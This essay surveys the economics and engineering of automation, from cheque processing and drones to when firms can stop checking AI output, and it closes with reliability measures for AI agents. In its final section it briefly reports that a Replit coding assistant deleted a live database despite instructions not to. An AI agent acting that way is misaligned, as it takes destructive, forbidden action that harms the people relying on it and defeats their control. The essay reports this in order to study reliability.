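# Does automating work require reliable AI decisions? Rules, judgement and the human control of drones

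## Rules, judgement and reliability

Automating a task means handing it from a person to a machine. Some tasks are easy to automate because somebody can write down every step in advance. Others require judgement, which here means deciding what to do when no written rule settles the case, and firms, regulators and armed forces have often kept a person doing those tasks. The question is how reliable a machine's decisions must be before it can replace that person.

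Drones, which are aircraft without a pilot on board, make a good test case. Software does much of the flying. It steadies the aircraft, follows a route and can bring the drone home if the radio link drops. People, who may be far away, still make many of the decisions, such as whether a yard is safe to lower a parcel into or whether a figure on a screen is a combatant. Drones therefore combine the easy and the hard kind of work. The harm from a mistake ranges from a broken parcel to a death, though the flying hardly changes, and this range helps to separate explanations that are difficult to tell apart elsewhere.

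One explanation for why people remain involved is that nobody can formalise their decisions. To formalise a decision is to state a rule so exactly that a machine can apply it without interpretation. This idea predates today's drones and comes from the study of office and factory work.

### What computers took over

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, set out to explain why firms that bought computers also wanted more graduates. They hypothesised that computers replace workers in tasks that a machine can do by following explicit rules, and complement workers (make them more productive) in solving problems and in complicated communication. They called the rule-based tasks "routine", whether or not the work was dull or low-skilled. Keeping a ledger and monitoring the temperature on a steel finishing line are routine because someone can specify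 the procedure completely. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were not routine in their sense.

The argument rests on a small model in which output is Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1, where L_R is routine labour, C is computing power and L_N is non-routine labour. The formula adds routine labour and computing, so either can replace the other, and the wage for routine work must fall with the price of computing. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so more computing makes each additional hour of non-routine work worth more.

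To test the model, the economists matched the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a catalogue of what American jobs require, to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work shrank from the 1970s while analytical and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries computerising fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same shift was small and statistically insignificant. The timing fits the model, but the evidence is a correlation. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of them with cheap computers.

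The hypothesis has since needed an amendment. Employment in routine-heavy jobs did fall, but wages in those jobs often rose, and Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), attribute the difference to which tasks remained. Computers took over much of accounting clerks' bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of these clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work and kept the counting and shelving; their numbers nearly tripled and their pay fell. Workers who stay in a job after automation may therefore be exercising judgement or doing simple manual work.

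The economists explained why some tasks are hard to program using an idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver cannot recite the rules by which she steers, and no textbook on cars would replace her skill. Autor (2014) named this observation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* and explained why it mattered for computers. A programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing the instructions for it. People crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, or recognise a bird from a glimpse, without knowing the steps, so programmers could not write instructions for these tasks.

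### A bank's cheques

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, had already observed the hypothesis in practice in two back offices of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank. They interviewed clerks and managers over 15 months and observed the work. Downstairs, the bank processed the 2.8 million cheques that customers deposited each day. Until the mid-1990s a single worker, the proof machine operator, removed the staples, keyed in the amount of every cheque, added up the batch, compared the total with the customer's deposit slip and looked for the mistake if the two didn't match.

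In 1994 the bank brought in cameras that photographed each cheque and software that read the amount. By 1999 the software could read about 57 per cent of the photographed cheques. The others went to a fast typist, who looked at the figures. If she could not read them, the cheque went to a slower typist, who compared the figures with the amount in words. Another worker tracked down deposits that did not balance.

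The number of workers the bank needed for every million cheques fell from 67 to 53, according to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the three economists' version for general readers. Fifteen of the 53 typed in amounts and 22 balanced deposits. The other 16 removed staples and turned the cheques to face the same way, a job that needs no training but that the bank had no machine to do.

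About 3 per cent of cheques went upstairs as exceptions, meaning cases that an automated process cannot settle and passes to a person. They included overdrafts, cheques on closed accounts, stopped payments, suspected frauds and large cheques that needed a signature check. Some 650 clerks worked through 65,000 exceptions a day, each handling one type. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then stop them, creating both a stop-payment case and an overdraft case. Two clerks who each saw only one of these cases could wrongly charge both fees. Managers regrouped the work so that one clerk dealt with all the exceptions on an account. After that, 530 clerks could do the same work, and the later arrival of cameras upstairs reduced the number to 470. Giving clerks a fuller view of each case accounted for two thirds of the gain in productivity.

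The bank appears to support the hypothesis, since software took the legible cheques and people kept the bad handwriting and the exceptions. But some details fit less well. The software could misread an amount or reject a cheque it had read correctly, and misreadings cost more because someone had to find and correct them later. The bank therefore tuned the software for the lowest total processing cost, so the number of cheques that reached a typist depended on the cost of mistakes as well as on what the software could read. Clerks had verified signatures only on cheques above $2,000, although the amount doesn't affect how hard it is to compare two signatures. Regulations also required the bank to return paper cheques to the banks that had issued them, which kept people busy packing parcels. The cost of errors and the law were already keeping people in work, regardless of whether a rule could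 be written for the task.

### Changing the surroundings

Engineers can also work around Polanyi's paradox without solving it. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, observed in 1960 that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility, and Autor builds on the point. Robots fit windscreens on a car assembly line, where each car arrives in the same position. Replacing a broken windscreen has much the same purpose, but technicians do this work because every broken windscreen is a slightly different problem.

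A warehouse system made by Kiva, a firm that Amazon bought in 2012, shows how far designers can go in adapting a workplace to its robots. Kiva's robots could not pick a toy or a shoebox off a shelf, so the designers put the goods on uniform movable racks and had the robots carry whole racks across a level floor. People at the edge loaded and unloaded the racks, which limited the awkward handling to two places. Google's experimental car of the period worked on a similar principle, comparing its sensor readings with maps that engineers had prepared by hand. If the street no longer matched the map, for example because a police officer was directing traffic where the map showed a signal, the car called on its human operator to take over.

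How often a machine needs a person therefore depends on more than the task. Designers can reduce the number of exceptions by choosing where, when and in what conditions the machine works. The open sky has far fewer things to hit than a street, which partly explains why software took over so much of the flying long before anyone had written down what a good driver knows. Designers have much less control over conditions in a yard, at a road junction or on a battlefield.

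### Rules that nobody wrote

Machine learning poses a deeper problem for the hypothesis. Engineers give a system many examples instead of instructions, and it works out statistically what distinguishes them. Autor uses the example of recognising a chair. If a programmer defines a chair as having legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program will miss stools, but if the programmer drops the back, it will accept tables. A learning system replaces the definition with many pictures that people have labelled "chair" or "not a chair", and it may then recognise chairs unlike any in the collection.

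That means a machine may be able to do a job even if no one can write the rule for it. The economist Daniel Susskind has pressed this point hardest. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) lists tasks that the literature had placed beyond automation and that machines soon performed to some degree. A limited driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper, and an application that identifies birds came out the same year that Autor named that task as a hard one. Susskind notes, though, that the 2003 paper had said only that such tasks were out of reach "at present".

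Susskind and Autor differ over why the forecasts failed. Autor holds that learning systems infer rules that people follow but cannot state. Susskind replies that a machine need not follow human rules. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million moves a second, which no human player does. A later system drew on 129,450 past cases to classify photographs of skin blemishes as accurately as dermatologists. Susskind would therefore ask whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can compose a routine by which a machine does it, rather than whether people can explain how they do it themselves.

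This seems right as an account of what machines can do, and events since have favoured it, but it leaves open when someone should rely on them. An inspector can read a written rule and work out what it will do in a case that has not yet arisen. A learned rule is usually opaque, which Susskind concedes in a footnote and takes as a further reason not to assume that the machine has copied ours. But if the machine follows a rule of its own, its success on familiar cases gives less assurance about unfamiliar ones, since it may fail where no person would. Autor reported a worry among some computer scientists that learning systems would "get it right" on average and miss many of the most important exceptions. That worry has lasted better than his account of what the technology could do in 2014, which is now out of date.

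The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) records a demonstration that the engineering professor Mary Cummings presented at a workshop on drones in American airspace. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign led a machine-vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign. A person would have seen a stop sign with tape on it. Engineers may well have fixed that weakness since, but a high score on ordinary signs would not have revealed it.

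Reliability here means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds and how bad its failures are, as distinct from its average success rate. Suppose two programs each read 97 cheques in 100 correctly, but one makes small slips at random while the other misreads every cheque above a certain amount. A bank could tolerate the first program's errors far more easily. Researchers now measure such differences directly in AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step office tasks.

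Human judgement is opaque too, and examiners license drivers after a short test without seeing the rules in their heads. They can do this because long experience shows how people who pass such a test drive afterwards, including on streets where nobody tested them. A new kind of machine has no such record, so it has to be tested in conditions close to those in which it will work. That testing may be expensive even if the machine can do the task.

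There is also an economic reason why attention settles on the last unreliable step. Autor cites a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which one failed step ruins the whole product. Perfecting one step therefore adds little value while several others are unreliable, but much more once the others work. In a drone that flies itself almost without fault, the remaining decisions are the unreliable step, which can either be improved or given to a person.

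### Where uncertainty grows

Cummings arranged tasks on a scale from skills to rules, knowledge and finally expertise. A pilot first masters basic control, which frees attention for learning procedures, then for understanding the system and finally for handling situations the procedures don't cover. On a drone, holding height in a gust is a skill, and turning back at a set battery level is a rule. Working out why two instruments give conflicting readings takes knowledge, and choosing where to land a crippled aircraft takes expertise. Tasks become harder to automate along the scale, and the hardest are those that need expertise in very uncertain situations. Cummings argued that people have to be involved when uncertainty is likely.

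The order seems to conflict with Polanyi's example of the driver, whose tacit skill was supposed to be hard to automate. But Cummings calls skills easy to automate only if good sensors are available, which resolves most of the conflict. A drone can measure its height with an altimeter, whereas a car has no instrument that can detect what a cyclist intends to do.

The scale is limited as evidence because it is one expert's ordering of tasks, not a measurement. The same talk also included a result suggesting that keeping a person for uncertain moments does not guarantee a quick response. In a small experiment with an army drone, operators either controlled the aircraft directly or supervised a computer that did so. Supervision helped in normal conditions. During a simulated accident, it could slow things down, though it did no worse than direct control, according to the National Academies summary.

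A decision can also be uncertain in two ways. Sometimes the facts are unclear, as when the clerk cannot tell whether a digit is a 1 or a 7, or the drone operator cannot tell whether a man is carrying a rifle or a spade. These questions have a correct answer, and a sharper picture or a few more minutes may reveal it. At other times everyone agrees on the facts but the standard needs interpreting. A delivery company may tell its staff not to fly where it would be "unsafe" and leave them to decide what that means beside a playground. Under the law of war, commanders must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and they cannot settle that question with a camera.

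Machine learning handles doubt about the facts better than doubt about the standard. People can often find out later what the facts were and mark the machine's answer right or wrong. When the standard is in doubt, the only labels available are other people's decisions. A system can learn to predict those decisions. Dana Remus and Frank Levy, whom Susskind quotes, describe software that forecasts how judges will rule from the features of past cases. But predicting a ruling is different from having the authority to make one, and where judges disagree, there is no settled answer to predict. Better sensors and more data should therefore remove people from factual questions first.

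### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers picture control as a loop in which a machine senses its surroundings, a person or machine decides what to do, the machine acts, and the cycle repeats. A human is "in the loop" if the machine acts only after a person has decided, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

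These phrases describe single functions better than whole machines. Cummings complained that her students took "levels of automation" too literally, when one mission may combine several levels and change them with the phase of flight. The same drone can correct for gusts faster than anyone could react, follow a route while a person supervises, and release a weapon only when a person orders it. Calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" or "remotely controlled" therefore gives little information about how each function is controlled.

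What counts as "in time" also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected later. When the bank's software misread an amount and posted it, no one was ready to stop the entry, but a clerk or customer could have it corrected the following week. A strike can't be undone, so a person can prevent the mistake only by intervening before it happens.

### Five reasons to keep a person

The bank, the warehouse and the cockpit suggest five explanations for why a person stays in a job that a machine can partly do. Several may hold at once. We can distinguish them by what each predicts when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

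- No formal rule. Nobody can state the rule for the decision, or train a system that can be trusted with new cases. If this is the main reason, people should stay for unclear decisions even when little is at stake, and should leave once somebody finds a rule or a dependable substitute for one.
- Costly errors. The machine may decide quite well, but a mistake would be grave or impossible to undo. We should then see machines making the same kind of decision alone where errors are cheap. The bank rationed its clerks' attention in a similar way, having them verify signatures only on large cheques.
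- Costly checking. The verification cost is the time and money a person needs to find out whether a machine's output is right. At the bank the deposit slip supplied a nearly free check on the total. Where no such check exists and reviewing the work takes as long as doing it, the machine saves nothing.
- Legal duty. A statute, a regulator or a military order requires a person, whatever the machine can do. A change in the text would remove the person without any change in the technology, much as the packers of paper cheques depended on the regulations for their jobs.
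- A person within reach. Handing over an exception works only if the link holds and the situation can wait for an answer. This reason cuts both ways: a good connection and a slow decision let a person stay, while jamming or sheer speed can push the person out even though the decision is as unclear as before.

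## When a firm can stop checking a machine's work

A firm can decide how far to rely on a machine by comparing what its mistakes cost with what it costs to look for them. Economists have recently begun to model this comparison for AI, and their work suggests that there is no single success rate above which a task no longer needs a person. A firm may benefit from a system that usually fails if the failures are obvious and cost little, and it may still need someone to check a system that almost never fails.

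### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. In a "manual" step, a person does the work without AI. In an "augmented" step, AI does the work and a person reviews the output. In an "automated" step, AI does the work and its output goes straight to another AI step without human review. The data scientist in the example defines the question and presents the findings herself. AI does the three steps in between, and she reviews only the report. The paper calls such a run of AI steps a chain.

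One review is enough because an attempt counts as successful only if every step in the chain has succeeded. Wrong data produce a wrong report, and the economists assume that the reviewer will notice. She then has the AI repeat the whole chain until the report is right. The expected time she spends on a chain running from step ℓ to step r is

t_r / (q_ℓ × … × q_r)

where t_r is the time she needs to manage one attempt at the last step, including writing the request and checking the result, and each q is the probability that the AI completes a step correctly. If attempts succeed with probability p, she will need 1/p of them on average, which is why the probabilities appear underneath. The earlier steps add no checking time of their own. They only make it more likely that she has to start again.

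Suppose three chained steps each succeed with probability q, a final check takes ten minutes and catches every failure, and doing the work by hand takes 40 minutes. Ignoring the time spent writing requests, the expected checking time is 10/q³. At q = 0.9 this is about 14 minutes, a large saving. At q = 0.6 it is 46 minutes, so working by hand is faster. The break-even point is near q = 0.63, where the chain succeeds only one time in four. If the person instead spent ten minutes checking each step, the expected time would be 30/q, and AI would save time only when q was above 0.75. Removing the intermediate checks therefore lets a less reliable system save time.

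Giving the machine a step that a person does better can also save time. Suppose the data scientist can find the data herself in five minutes. If AI did only that step, with a success rate of 0.9, checking its work at ten minutes per attempt would take her 11 minutes on average, so she should keep the step. But if AI is already building the analysis and drafting the report, adding the data search to the chain raises her expected checking time by only 1.4 minutes. So a person can hand over a step for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone can formalise it.

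The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues imagine a ten-step job in which AI always succeeds at five easy steps and succeeds at five hard ones one time in ten. Each step takes five units of time by hand and one unit to manage with AI, so the hard steps are quicker to do by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 30 units, because each easy step needs its own check. If the easy steps come together, one check covers them all and the job takes 26. They compare a lecturer, who can hand over all the preparation for a lecture, with a tutor, whose preparation is mixed with questions from the student.

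Even a very unreliable AI system can save money if it lets a lower-paid worker do the job. In another of their examples, a step takes a skilled worker five units of time at a wage of five, so it costs 25. An AI system succeeds at the step only one time in eight, but a worker with a wage of one can manage each attempt in one unit of time. Using the AI therefore takes eight units of time on average and costs 8. This works only if the lower-paid worker can recognise a correct answer that they could not have produced, which is true of a crossword but much less often of a medical diagnosis.

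The assumption about retries is also generous. A success rate of 0.6 may mean that the system succeeds on any given case six times in ten, or that it always succeeds on 60 per cent of cases and never on the others. If the second is true, retrying is useless. Suppose, in the three-step example, that whatever fails once will always fail, so the person does it by hand after one attempt. The break-even point stays at 0.63, but the expected time at q = 0.9 rises from 14 minutes to 21. Two systems with the same average score can therefore save different amounts of work.

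To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined a catalogue of American job tasks with data on which of those tasks people already do with AI. They found that steps done by AI tend to be next to one another, and that the same kind of step is more likely to be done by AI when the steps around it are. This fits the chaining account, but a language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, so the evidence depends on how well that order matches the way people work. The model also implies that firms will respond unevenly to better AI. In the summary of their working paper, Demirer and colleagues write that the returns to improving AI quality can be non-monotone, meaning that they need not rise or fall steadily. Small improvements may change little until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, when firms can drop several checks at once.

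### Dropping the last check

In the chaining model someone always checks the end of the chain. To see when a firm can drop that check too, compare the average cost of a case with and without it. Let f be the machine's failure rate, L the loss from a failure that gets through, v the cost of a check and d the share of failures that the checker catches. Without a check, a case costs fL. With a check, it costs v + f(1 − d)L, which is the price of the check plus the losses from failures that the checker misses. If we ignore the cost of repairing what she catches, the firm saves money by dropping the check when

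f < v / (dL)

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80 per cent of failures. If a failure costs $500, the firm should keep checking until the failure rate falls below 0.5 per cent. If a failure costs $5, the limit is 50 per cent, so the firm could stop checking a system that is wrong almost half the time. Repair costs raise the limit further, since catching a failure then saves only the difference between the loss and the repair. The decision is equally difficult whether a failure costs $500 or $5. We should expect this pattern if people stay because errors are costly, and it would be hard to explain if they stayed only because nobody could write the rule.

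The formula also has the awkward implication that the worse a check is, the easier it is to justify dropping it. If tired reviewers catch 40 per cent of failures instead of 80, the limit for a $500 loss doubles to 1 per cent, though the machine is no safer. A firm could improve the check instead, depending on what that would cost.

The firm also has to know the failure rate, f. To be about 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.5 per cent, the firm would need about 600 cases in a row without a failure, reviewed by someone who misses nothing. The cases would have to resemble those the machine will handle later. At $2 a check, the firm could afford this and could go on checking a sample afterwards in case conditions change. It could also check only the cases where a failure would be expensive. If one case in a thousand fails and the other numbers stay the same, checking is worth the money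 only when a failure would lose the firm more than $2,500. The bank that verified signatures only on cheques above $2,000 used the same reasoning.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm affects this calculation in several ways, most obviously by raising L. If somebody can correct a mistake next week, L is little more than the cost of the correction, but if nobody can, L is the entire harm. If that harm is $10 million, the limit falls to one failure in four million cases. Showing that a machine meets that standard would take about 12 million trials without a failure, which few organisations can run. The rest have to rely on simulation, an understanding of how the system fails, or a person.

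Timing also matters, because d counts only the failures that a person catches before they cause harm. A perfect review the next morning has a d of zero for a collision or a strike. If a society refuses to put a price on a certain harm, L has no finite value, and under the formula the firm can drop the check only if the machine never fails. The firm then needs a rule from elsewhere, usually the law.

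Averages are also a poor guide when one loss can ruin the firm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) discusses Knight Capital, an American trading firm that installed new software in August 2012. A configuration error reactivated old code, and the system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired it, so the firm had no long run over which to average the loss against earlier savings.

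Srivastava and Sah define expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that it causes harm, times the severity of that harm. The second probability depends on how much the firm has automated. In the calculation above, it is 1 without a check and 1 − d with one. They argue that organisations spend too much on making failures rarer and too little on stopping them from spreading. They also expect risk to rise faster with automation where harm is irreversible.

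That expectation is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. They estimate that halting switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut Knight's expected loss to about $74 million, but they simply assumed that only 15 per cent of failures would then have caused harm. By their own figures, better testing would have reduced it further, to $45 million. They also derived the failure probability, 98 per cent, from the loss in the one incident they were explaining. The case does show that a machine's speed can determine how much a mistake costs, since a fault that loses roughly $10 million a minute leaves a person little time to notice it.

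### Paying for accuracy

Instead of checking a machine, a firm can pay for a better one. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ask how much accuracy is worth buying. They study computer vision, software that interprets images, and assume that a firm adapts a model to each task by enlarging it and giving it more examples and more training. Each addition improves accuracy less than the last, so the firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. If that happens before the machine matches a person, people do the rest of the work. Li and colleagues call this partial automation and argue that it is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run.

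They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that rises with the number of possible answers, to work out how much labour a given accuracy saves. A machine that narrows 500 possible species to three removes most of the uncertainty, and they assume it removes a similar share of the work. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a part is defective, they calculate that a small system replaces about 80 per cent of the human effort. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large replaces 91 per cent. With 500 possible answers, the same expansion raises the share from 35 to 75 per cent.

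The link between uncertainty and working time comes from experiments on how quickly people react, read and make simple choices. Applying it to a zoologist or radiologist also assumes that the expert accepts the machine's shortlist. If she has to go back to the image to check that the right answer is on the list, she may save hardly any time. The chaining model includes this checking time, which Li and colleagues mostly leave out.

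They applied the model to 420 visual tasks in American jobs. In late 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people who knew those jobs. They asked, among other things, how often workers make mistakes, and used the answers to set the accuracy a machine would have to reach. If each firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worth paying for on only 10.8 per cent, measured by wages, of the work that computer vision could technically do. Partial automation accounted for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, mainly because most are too small to spread the cost of development.

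If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared one system for a task, the share worth automating would rise to 96.7 per cent. If the whole economy shared it, the share would reach 99.6 per cent, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. Partial automation dominates when every firm builds its own system, but it nearly disappears when a supplier can sell one system to everybody, as AI companies increasingly do. The low figure for single firms may also be out of date, since a firm avoids most of the cost of adapting a general model if the model is already accurate enough.

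So in this model people often stay because their employer is too small to justify replacing them, which can be true even without a missing rule or a need for judgement. But the model has no term for the harm that a mistake causes. Li and colleagues find that machines could take over about 24 per cent of airport security screeners' working time if systems were shared across an industry, among the largest shares for any group of workers. Nearly all of this would be full automation, and the tasks include inspecting X-ray images of bags. Under the model, a machine is accurate enough if its error rate matches the average screener's, whether the errors are needless searches or missed weapons, though the difference would matter to any airport.

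### Work that takes years to prove wrong

So far v has been a fixed $2. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, try to explain what determines it. They set the cost of verifying a task at

w × t / S

where t is the time it takes for the true result to appear, S is the checker's experience, and w is her wage, which rises with experience. A compiler, the program that translates code for a computer, reveals an error in milliseconds. A venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. Experts can shorten the wait by recognising early signs of trouble, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, hiring a better expert makes the check dearer.

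Catalini and colleagues multiply the expert's wage by several years, even though she does not spend them looking at the file, because she remains responsible for the result all that time. This reasoning has some merit, but the formula is an assumption that they have not estimated from data. Slow feedback also has a simpler effect that may matter more. A lender that learns after five years which loans were bad cannot measure f or d in the meantime, so it cannot tell whether it has met the condition for dropping the check.

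Catalini and colleagues predict that AI will cut the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because computing power can grow but expert time is fixed. More and more tasks will then be cheap for machines to do but too expensive to verify. They argue that many firms will use the machine unchecked on such tasks, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the harm. Under the formula for dropping a check, if a failure does $500 of damage but the firm pays only $50 of it, the highest failure rate the firm will accept without checking rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Dropping the check can then make financial sense for the firm while being too risky for everyone else. Liability rules that made the firm pay the full $500 would restore the lower limit, and so could keep a person in the job even if they didn't require one.

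Two of their other arguments concern the quality of the checker. Junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work may later run short of people able to check it. Using another AI system as the checker avoids the shortage, but if both systems have the same blind spots, d will be low for the failures that matter most. The problem eases where somebody can build an independent test. A set of tests that a program must pass gives a quick answer without an expert, as the bank's deposit slips did.

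### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

The calculations above treat a person's time as a cost to reduce. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider how a worker uses the time that automation frees. They build on Kremer's model of production, in which one failed step ruins the product, and assume that a job's output is found by multiplying the qualities of its tasks. The worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, she spends longer on the others and does them better.

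Suppose a worker does two tasks, each to a quality of 0.8 out of 1, and the whole job is worth the product, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A machine takes over one task and does it slightly worse, at 0.7. If the worker can use the freed time to raise the other task to 0.95, the job is worth 0.665, so the firm gains even though the machine is worse than she was at its task. With a machine at 0.5, the job would be worth only 0.475, or 0.5 if she did her remaining task perfectly. Whether the firm gains from automation therefore depends on how much the remaining task improves with attention, as well as on how the machine compares with the worker at the task it takes over.

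In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and more on strategy, and a radiologist who leaves routine sorting to software and concentrates on difficult diagnoses. In such jobs, automation can make the remaining worker more valuable, and her pay may rise. It also raises the reward for automating the last task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may need to adopt machines for several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. Like the chaining model, this implies that the number of people in a job can stay steady for years and then fall quickly. The fact that a person still does a task is therefore weak evidence that it can't be automated.

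### Whether the checker improves the decision

The analysis so far assumes that checkers leave the machine's correct outputs alone, but real checkers sometimes change them. Let e be the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly changes, and suppose that each of these changes costs as much as a machine failure. The check prevents losses of fdL and causes losses of (1 − f)eL. If the machine fails 0.5 per cent of the time and the checker catches 80 per cent of failures, wrongly changing one correct output in 200 makes the check harmful overall, even if it is free. Checking is more likely to be harmful as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that the checker could wrongly change.

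*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mistake that a competent person can make when using AI advice. A doctor has her own information about a patient and receives advice from an AI system. The advice may rest partly on evidence she has already seen, but she treats it as independent. Economists call this correlation neglect, and earlier experiments have shown that people do it.

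Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease, and a test result is four times as likely if he has it as if he doesn't. The doctor should put the probability at 80 per cent. An AI system uses the same result and also gives 80 per cent. If she treats this as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 94 per cent. If she treats patients only when she is at least 90 per cent sure, she will treat this patient when she should not, even though the AI's estimate was correct.

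Amin and colleagues divide the effect of an AI's advice into the value of the new information it contains and the harm from misusing it. The balance depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, even a person who ignores it does better with the AI than either would alone. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. If the overlap is large, the person should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace her. If AI keeps improving and people go on using it as badly as before, the AI alone eventually does best in every case.

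This result is theoretical, and its last step assumes that people never get better at using advice, which training might change. It still gives a useful way to judge any human check, by how much the checker knows beyond the information given to the machine. A doctor who has examined the patient may have a good deal to add, but a reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs and recommendation has much less.

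*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a well-known study of bail, compared an algorithm with judges in New York City who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The researchers trained the algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. Nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied partly on comparing strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases more or less at random. In their simulations, following the algorithm could cut failures to return by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to return.

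The 2018 study compared judges with an algorithm, but did not show what would happen if judges could see its predictions and overrule them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail judges who could do both. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Some judges evidently know something that the algorithm doesn't use, but letting every judge overrule it made predictions worse overall. This result doesn't answer one objection to the 2018 study, which is that judges decide how much risk justifies locking someone up as well as how large the risk is, and a record of who failed to return cannot settle the first question.

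Results in medicine are mixed. Amin and colleagues cite studies in which AI advice improved the reading of medical images, and others in which explaining the advice did not stop people from relying on it too much. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not always improve radiologists' diagnoses. In later work, the same group found it better to let the machine decide the cases where its prediction was confident and have a person decide the uncertain ones. Once the cases were divided this way, showing people the prediction helped little, because they gave it too little weight and made less effort when it looked confident.

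Dividing the cases this way saves checking time and avoids much of the double-counting. The bank did something similar when its software passed illegible cheques to a typist. But the method depends on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty. Catalini and colleagues cite 2019 research in which neural networks, the kind of learning system behind most current AI, were overconfident when conditions differed from those in their training data. An overconfident system would keep the unfamiliar cases that a person most needed to check.

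## AI agents in office work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works towards a goal in several steps. Other software lets the model search the web, run code, change a database or send a message, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. The bank's cheque reader only had to produce a number, but an agent that rebooks an airline passenger has to find the booking, apply the fare rules, charge the right amount and change nothing else. The airline learns little from an average success rate about whether the same request will succeed tomorrow, or whether a failure will mean a clumsy reply or a cancelled flight.

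In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure aspects of reliability that an average score leaves out. The researchers, all at Princeton University, compared safety standards in aviation, nuclear power, cars and other industries to find concerns that recur under different names. They identified four, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and developed twelve measures to assess them.

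### Four parts of reliability

An agent is consistent if it behaves in the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. An airline would struggle to defend an agent that approved a refund in three attempts out of five and refused it in the other two, on the same facts. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over all the tasks. Success in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five scores only 0.04, and five out of five scores 1. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, which sounds odd but has a practical point: a firm can find out which tasks such an agent always fails and give them to someone else. Other measures of consistency compare the steps the agent takes and the time and money it uses, since a firm can hardly budget for a request that costs 50 times as much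 on one day as on the next.

A robust agent keeps working when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. A website may time out, a database may change its date format, or a customer may say "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1.

Predictability means being able to tell in advance which tasks an agent will get wrong. The researchers ask the agent how confident it is and compare its stated confidence with the results in two ways. Calibration measures whether the percentages are accurate, for example whether tasks with 80 per cent confidence succeed 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence every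 time is perfectly calibrated, but its manager can't use that number to decide which work to check. A firm that wants people to handle exceptions needs discrimination more than calibration, because it can send them the least confident cases even if the percentages are wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. Suppose two agents each manage files correctly 80 per cent of the time. One puts the rest in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes deletes them permanently. They are equally accurate, but the second does more harm. In a similar case, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

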